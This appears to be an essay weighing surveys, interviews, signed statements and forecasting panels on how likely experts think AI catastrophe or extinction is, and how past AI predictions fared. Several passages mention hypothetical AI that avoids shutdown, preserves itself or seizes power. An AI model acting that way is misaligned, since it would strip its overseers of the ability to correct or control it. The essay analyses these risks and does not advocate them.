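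One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The usual argument that advanced AI is dangerous depends on it, but 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. A third said the same of the alignment problem. The least concerned people were the least familiar with such ideas, and the most concerned knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

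Opinions fell into two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that will never have goals of its own and that we can always turn off. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. But many people didn't fit either cluster. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a real danger.

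Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts better. This might help, but the correlation could also exist because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Safety researchers, who learn these terms as part of their job, made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came through a fellowship that Field also belonged to. Knowing the arguments also doesn't guarantee agreement. LeCun has debated this idea with Russell and still rejects the conclusion.

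The survey does make it harder to treat the average researcher's lack of concern as a considered judgment. Many of these researchers know how to build AI but have not studied the arguments that it is dangerous, just as an expert in engine design may not have studied road safety.

### Laboratories and universities

What researchers think also depends on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine at universities. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

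Their main reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make other dangers arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself, although doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

We can't conclude that 80% of AI researchers share this concern, because nearly everyone interviewed had a reason to have thought about the subject already. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops on related work. The other ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, including some contacts made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewers did look for people who disagreed.

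The interviews are more useful for showing how companies and universities differ. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as teaching a machine to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing. Company staff said they discussed the subject regularly and their leaders encouraged them to. A PhD student said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

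Conitzer traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised far too much. Participants gave other explanations. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics answered that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate, and that academics who believe strongly in AI tend to leave for the companies. All of these explanations could be true at once, and they still wouldn't settle who is right about AI.

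Sociologists have long argued that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away, who see the results but not the difficulties. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this. But it's unclear who is closest to AI. More than three-quarters of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and a professor may understand the mathematics well without having used the models that companies haven't released.

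Events since the interviews have favoured the companies' side, at least on what machines can do. One PhD student told the interviewers that current language models couldn't produce groundbreaking ideas, which may have been true of the models of 2025. About a year later, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a construction that a leading specialist considers completely new. Conitzer writes that AI researchers now find it very hard to name a concrete task that AI surely won't manage soon. He adds that some of them think it will overtake people in all mental work before long, yet they don't appear to have changed how they live.

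### A lower bar for catastrophe

Studies can also get alarming numbers by counting more events as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

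The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 kinds. For each kind they knew about, experts estimated how likely it was to cause each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, within five years. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons.

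In this study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005, so an AI-assisted cyberattack that cost as much would qualify. Human extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the million-death threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments had different participants, so the higher threshold may not explain the whole gap, but it must explain a lot of it.

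It would also be a mistake to add the 18 risks together. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

But a single disaster could belong to several categories. One in which an AI system helped someone build a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the categories overlapped completely, the overall chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The researchers didn't ask for a combined estimate, and they warn readers not to assume that it is high.

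The study also asked the experts for both their worries and their probability estimates, so the two can be compared directly. When all the experts picked the three dangers that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24, although it ranked only 20th for severity. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was in the top three for only 27% of the experts.

The experts' estimate for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones fell from about 17% to 9% if people took practical and affordable precautions. So even this panel thought that what people do next would make a large difference.

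### Who answers

In February 2026, a small summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields polled its participants. Among the 59 who allowed the organisers to publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the median that AI Impacts got for a similar question. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median participant expected that by 2033 machines would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

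The people at this summit know the arguments better than almost anyone. But people who think the danger is tiny rarely spend their careers trying to prevent it, so a poll of such specialists would find a lot of concern whether or not it was justified. Polling priests about whether God exists has the same problem. The 25% could still be right, but we can't treat it as what any informed person would conclude.

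When asked where people working on existential risk should direct their efforts, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, even this group leaned slightly towards doing less about AI that seizes power for itself. Their answers were about where extra effort would do the most good, which again is a separate question from what is most likely.

Every study of this kind has some selection, though the amount varies a great deal.

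| Study | Invited | Took part | Rate | How the organisers chose people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | Recent authors at six leading venues |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% | Random draw from authors of AI papers posted online |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | Mostly authors at one leading conference |
| Field and colleagues | 182 | 25 | 14% | Work on the subject, workshops and recommendations |
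| Saeri and colleagues | 826 | 163 | 20% | Contact lists and recommendations; others of the 272 applied or came through professional networks |

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that includes everyone who began the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed responses from 4.3%. They offered no payment, whereas AI Impacts paid $50, which probably explains part of the difference in response rates.

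A higher response rate doesn't make a study more representative. The Delphi study has the highest rate in the table, but it recruited specialists in AI risks, and Saeri and colleagues warn that those who volunteer may be more worried than other experts. The UCL team drew names at random from the broadest list, but about 95% of those researchers didn't take part. No one knows whether they were calmer, more frightened or just busy. The survey was available only in English, and only 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

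### What a signature can show

Signed statements are a different kind of evidence from surveys, because signatories put their names and reputations behind what they sign, while survey respondents answer anonymously and risk nothing. But organisers word these statements to attract signatures, and a list of names doesn't show how many people read the statement and refused to sign.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known example in May 2023. The one-sentence statement, which Field quotes, called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign. The signatures show only that these people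 considered the danger worth serious effort.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They write that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the results.

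They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) calls the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". That probably helped to attract signatures, but it also means that a signatory may want the option of a slowdown without wanting the slowdown itself.

Some of the personal comments published with the statement are much stronger. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, writes that the companies are very close to AI that can exceed the best people "on almost every metric of intelligence". Leo Gao of OpenAI compares an intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". These comments are evidence that people who build the systems believe in the danger, and not only outsiders influenced by films. They don't prove that the danger is real.

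### Hype, self-interest and what a warning costs

Critics usually reply that these people have something to sell, and that new rules might hurt small competitors more than large ones. Governments can have motives too. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". O’Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake.

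The UCL survey found no sign that researchers in industry are more alarmed than those at universities, though we would expect them to be if money were the main reason for the alarm. Researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries *too much* about AI's risks and to name hype as their main worry. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry and academia. Most of these firms are not at the frontier, so the result doesn't rule out a financial motive at the few companies that are. It does suggest that firms are ordinarily tempted to play the danger down, as one would expect from how other industries have treated the risks of their products.

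A reputation for danger can also disrupt an AI company's business, and a company that only wanted to look powerful could find less disruptive ways to do it. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its model training.

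Other people who give the same warning have no product to sell. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Coxon quit his job at Anthropic and, Common Dreams reports, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

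Such people do have something to gain. Warnings bring attention and invitations to speak, and many safety researchers would need a new career if the danger turned out to be imaginary. People who dismiss the danger can have interests too. Huang, who thinks there is too much alarm, runs a company that sells the chips used for AI. Motives are mixed on both sides, so we can't learn much from them about who is right.

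Critics also ask why people who believe AI could kill everyone go on building it. The signatories answer that no company or country can safely stop alone. If one of five companies stops, the other four carry on, so the danger hardly changes and the most cautious company loses its influence. The Trump administration reasons the same way about countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes its position that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A person can therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep building AI. But the same reasoning also suits someone who wants to keep a well-paid job, and outsiders can't tell from words alone whether a person is sincere.

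If people make sacrifices to give a warning, that is evidence that they are sincere, but they can still be wrong. The charge of self-interest therefore matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how close AI companies are to automating their own research.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Even sincere and accurate warnings could do harm if they drew attention away from problems that already exist. Floridi made this objection in 2016, and the UCL team makes a version of it. The team wants policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

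The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants, chosen at random, read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. All of them then rated how much various risks concerned them.

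The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, people worried considerably more about present harms than about extinction. Concern about one danger from AI doesn't seem to reduce concern about another. The Delphi results fit this, since the experts who gave high probabilities to dangerous capabilities and weapons belonged to a panel that also rated false information and the concentration of power among the most severe risks.

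But the experiments measured what members of the public felt shortly after reading a few headlines. Legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets, so time or money spent on one danger may well leave less for others, even if nobody's concern changes. To test that, researchers would have to track bills and grants instead of opinions.

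## Forecasting panels and how predictions have turned out

Surveys, interviews and signed statements show what AI researchers believe. Those beliefs deserve more trust if similar beliefs have proved correct. People have made predictions about AI with specific dates since the 1950s, and some of those predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed.

### Early promises

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 a magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within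 three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists all of these, along with Moravec's forecast of humanlike computers by about 2010.

We can't learn how often experts are wrong from a collection of failed predictions, because it leaves out the experts who were right or declined to guess. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, thinks people often exaggerate how much hype there was even in the 1960s.

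Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala were more systematic. For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), they collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, which is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember to check. They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no evidence for it. Their best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her.

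If experts always say that advanced AI is "about twenty years" away, their forecasts contain almost no information about when it will arrive. The AI Impacts surveys don't quite fit that pattern, because the forecasts have moved closer. The date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The 2023 figure does fall between 15 and 25 years, though, so it could count as "about twenty".

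### A panel built to be checked

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to keep a proper record of AI predictions. It puts new questions to the same people about once a month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, staff at AI companies, members of the public and about 60 "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

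The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest results on timelines, from a survey run between April 20 and May 11. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

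The "if" matters. An expert with exactly these views gives AGI a chance of only

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050. That is more cautious than the AI Impacts respondents of 2023, who gave even odds by 2047 to machines that could do physical work too. It is also decades later than the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026. But the LEAP panellists answered before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, and before the reports on AI's share of AI research.

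A second survey, from May 19 to June 10, covered risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a 62% chance, according to the median expert, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years:

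| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' median estimates. In the rapid case, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 was 15%, so AI would account for most of the danger.

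The panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These controls didn't count because both models had already been released. Exact wording makes a forecast checkable, but it can also exclude events very close to the one predicted.

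### When a vote share passed for a probability

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description at the end of that year. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but readers on an online forum noticed that it was a prediction of the panellists' votes.

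The two numbers can easily differ. Suppose an expert thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and 10% would choose it anyway if it weren't. If the expert's own probability of rapid progress is *p*, the share to predict is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

This comes to 23% when *p* is about 16%. An expert who expected the panel to be less reliable could give the same answer with a very different *p*.

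The institute had a sensible reason for asking in this way, since anyone can count the votes in 2030 but nobody can score a private opinion about whether progress was "rapid". It corrected the wording of its report after the criticism, but that doesn't fix the answers, because at least one panellist admitted misreading the question and others probably did too. The "slow" description was also fairly ambitious, with robots that can make coffee and unload the dishwasher in some homes, so choosing it doesn't mean expecting stagnation.

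### The first answers to come due

Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, (p − o)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60%. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and a quarter said 30% or less. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which gives a forecast of 81% a Brier score of 0.04, one of 60% a score of 0.16 and one of 30% a score of 0.49, where lower is better.

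A single event can't show that 30% was a bad estimate, since things with a 30% chance happen quite often. The speed is more telling. If an expert thought the event equally likely in each of the next fifteen years, provided it hadn't happened yet, then 60% by 2040 implies a yearly chance *q* where

(1 − q)¹⁵ = 0.4

so q is about 6%. The same calculation gives about 10% for the expert at 81% and 2% for the one at 30%. The solution came within about a year, so it should have surprised many of the optimists as well.

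LEAP's forecasts for difficult programming problems went out of date even faster. For the hardest part of a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives median expert forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on December 20, 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. Four earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

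In the spring of 2026 the panel also predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

Scoring forecasts this early tends to make forecasters look as if they expected progress to be too slow, even if their forecasts are good on the whole. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be answered "yes" as soon as it happens, but it can't be answered "no" for another fourteen years. Questions about a date that has already passed don't have this problem.

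Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they predicted | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
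| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks, with small misses in both directions, but underestimated revenue by almost half and greatly overestimated public concern. Their views were unusual for the field. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The group predicted a year of technical progress fairly accurately, though many people would have called its members alarmist. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than the rest of the group.

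### Who was too slow and who was too bullish

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever those executives promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

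Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a reason to favor this conclusion, but he also lists his own mistakes. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, about a third of what the best models had reached by September. He says he erred partly because he gave too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, though it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

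Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd also predicted that the leading companies' revenue would reach a yearly rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may be too high. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, although events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

Bold public predictions have a worse record. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five as settled by September, four of them as failures. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by then also failed, but it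 had come true at his own company by September 2026, about the delay Todd recommends allowing for. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't apply to experts in general.

The superforecasters' poor showing is surprising because they qualified by predicting other things accurately. They had already done badly in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than was achieved.

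Perhaps superforecasters had learned to predict that nothing dramatic will happen, which is usually right in geopolitics. On the 38 questions settled by 2025, a program that always predicted "no change" did at least as well as the individual forecasters, and so did one that continued the current trend. But AI benchmark scores were rising steeply, so anyone who expected them to stay roughly the same was badly wrong.

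Forecasters can also be overconfident. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer, and found that both optimists and sceptics were too confident. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. Respondents could have guaranteed they were right by giving a range from 0 to 100, but hardly any did.

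### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over to extinction?

Many of the people who expected fast AI progress, and have been right so far, also fear extinction. Their record on progress isn't enough to show that they are probably right about extinction too, because someone can be good at extrapolating a trend without having any special insight into whether a superintelligence would overpower anyone.

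In the 2022 tournament, participants who did better on the settled questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. This is only weak evidence about AI in particular, because the accuracy score also covered questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

Its organisers also judged forecasts that nobody can check for decades by how well each person predicted the *other* participants' answers. Someone who understands the opposing arguments should do this well. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among the specialists, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

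That may favour the less worried, but it could also be because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low numbers, anyone who also gave a low number would predict the others fairly well without understanding any of the arguments, and anyone who gave 30% would predict them poorly.

How dangerous AI becomes will also depend on governments and public opinion, which forecasters predict much less well than technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, but neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* showed the same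 weakness when it predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

In the LEAP table, the median expert thinks a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid. The same panel has been underestimating progress, so by their own reasoning its members should perhaps now be more worried, although the factor of five is an untested guess.

### Do p(doom) numbers mean anything?

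In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI mean too little for governments to use. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers, but extinction from AI has no past cases to count and no precise theory from which to calculate its probability. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, putting a number on that judgement makes it look rigorous. They add that governments don't worry much about alien invasion, though nobody can rule that out either.

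Some of the people who give these estimates agree. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN that estimates like his own 10% to 20% are just a "gut feeling".

It would be hard to improve on gut feeling about the risk of catastrophe, because one century's outcome reveals little about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 1% and another at 10%. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. If the century passes safely, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, which are both excellent and barely help us choose between them. If everyone dies, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. We would need dozens of comparable centuries to tell a 1% forecaster from a 10% forecaster.

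Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can help policymakers even when the event is rare or unique. A number is a much more definite claim than a phrase like "a real risk", and we can see over time whose numbers on related questions prove accurate.

A government also can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate. If it does nothing, it is acting as though the danger were too small to justify the cost of a precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster *p* satisfies

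p × 0.5 × $10 trillion > $10 billion

which means any *p* above 0.2%. Hinton and someone who puts the danger at 1% can disagree by a factor of ten or more and still both support it. If the precaution costs $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 20%, and then it matters a great deal whether the right figure is 5% or 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against very expensive measures than against cheap ones.

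Military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, even though they don't all agree on how likely it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends treating AI the same way, by planning for several possible futures and specifying events that would make governments reconsider. One event it suggests is AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate of the share that Claude led in August 2026 was already about half that threshold.
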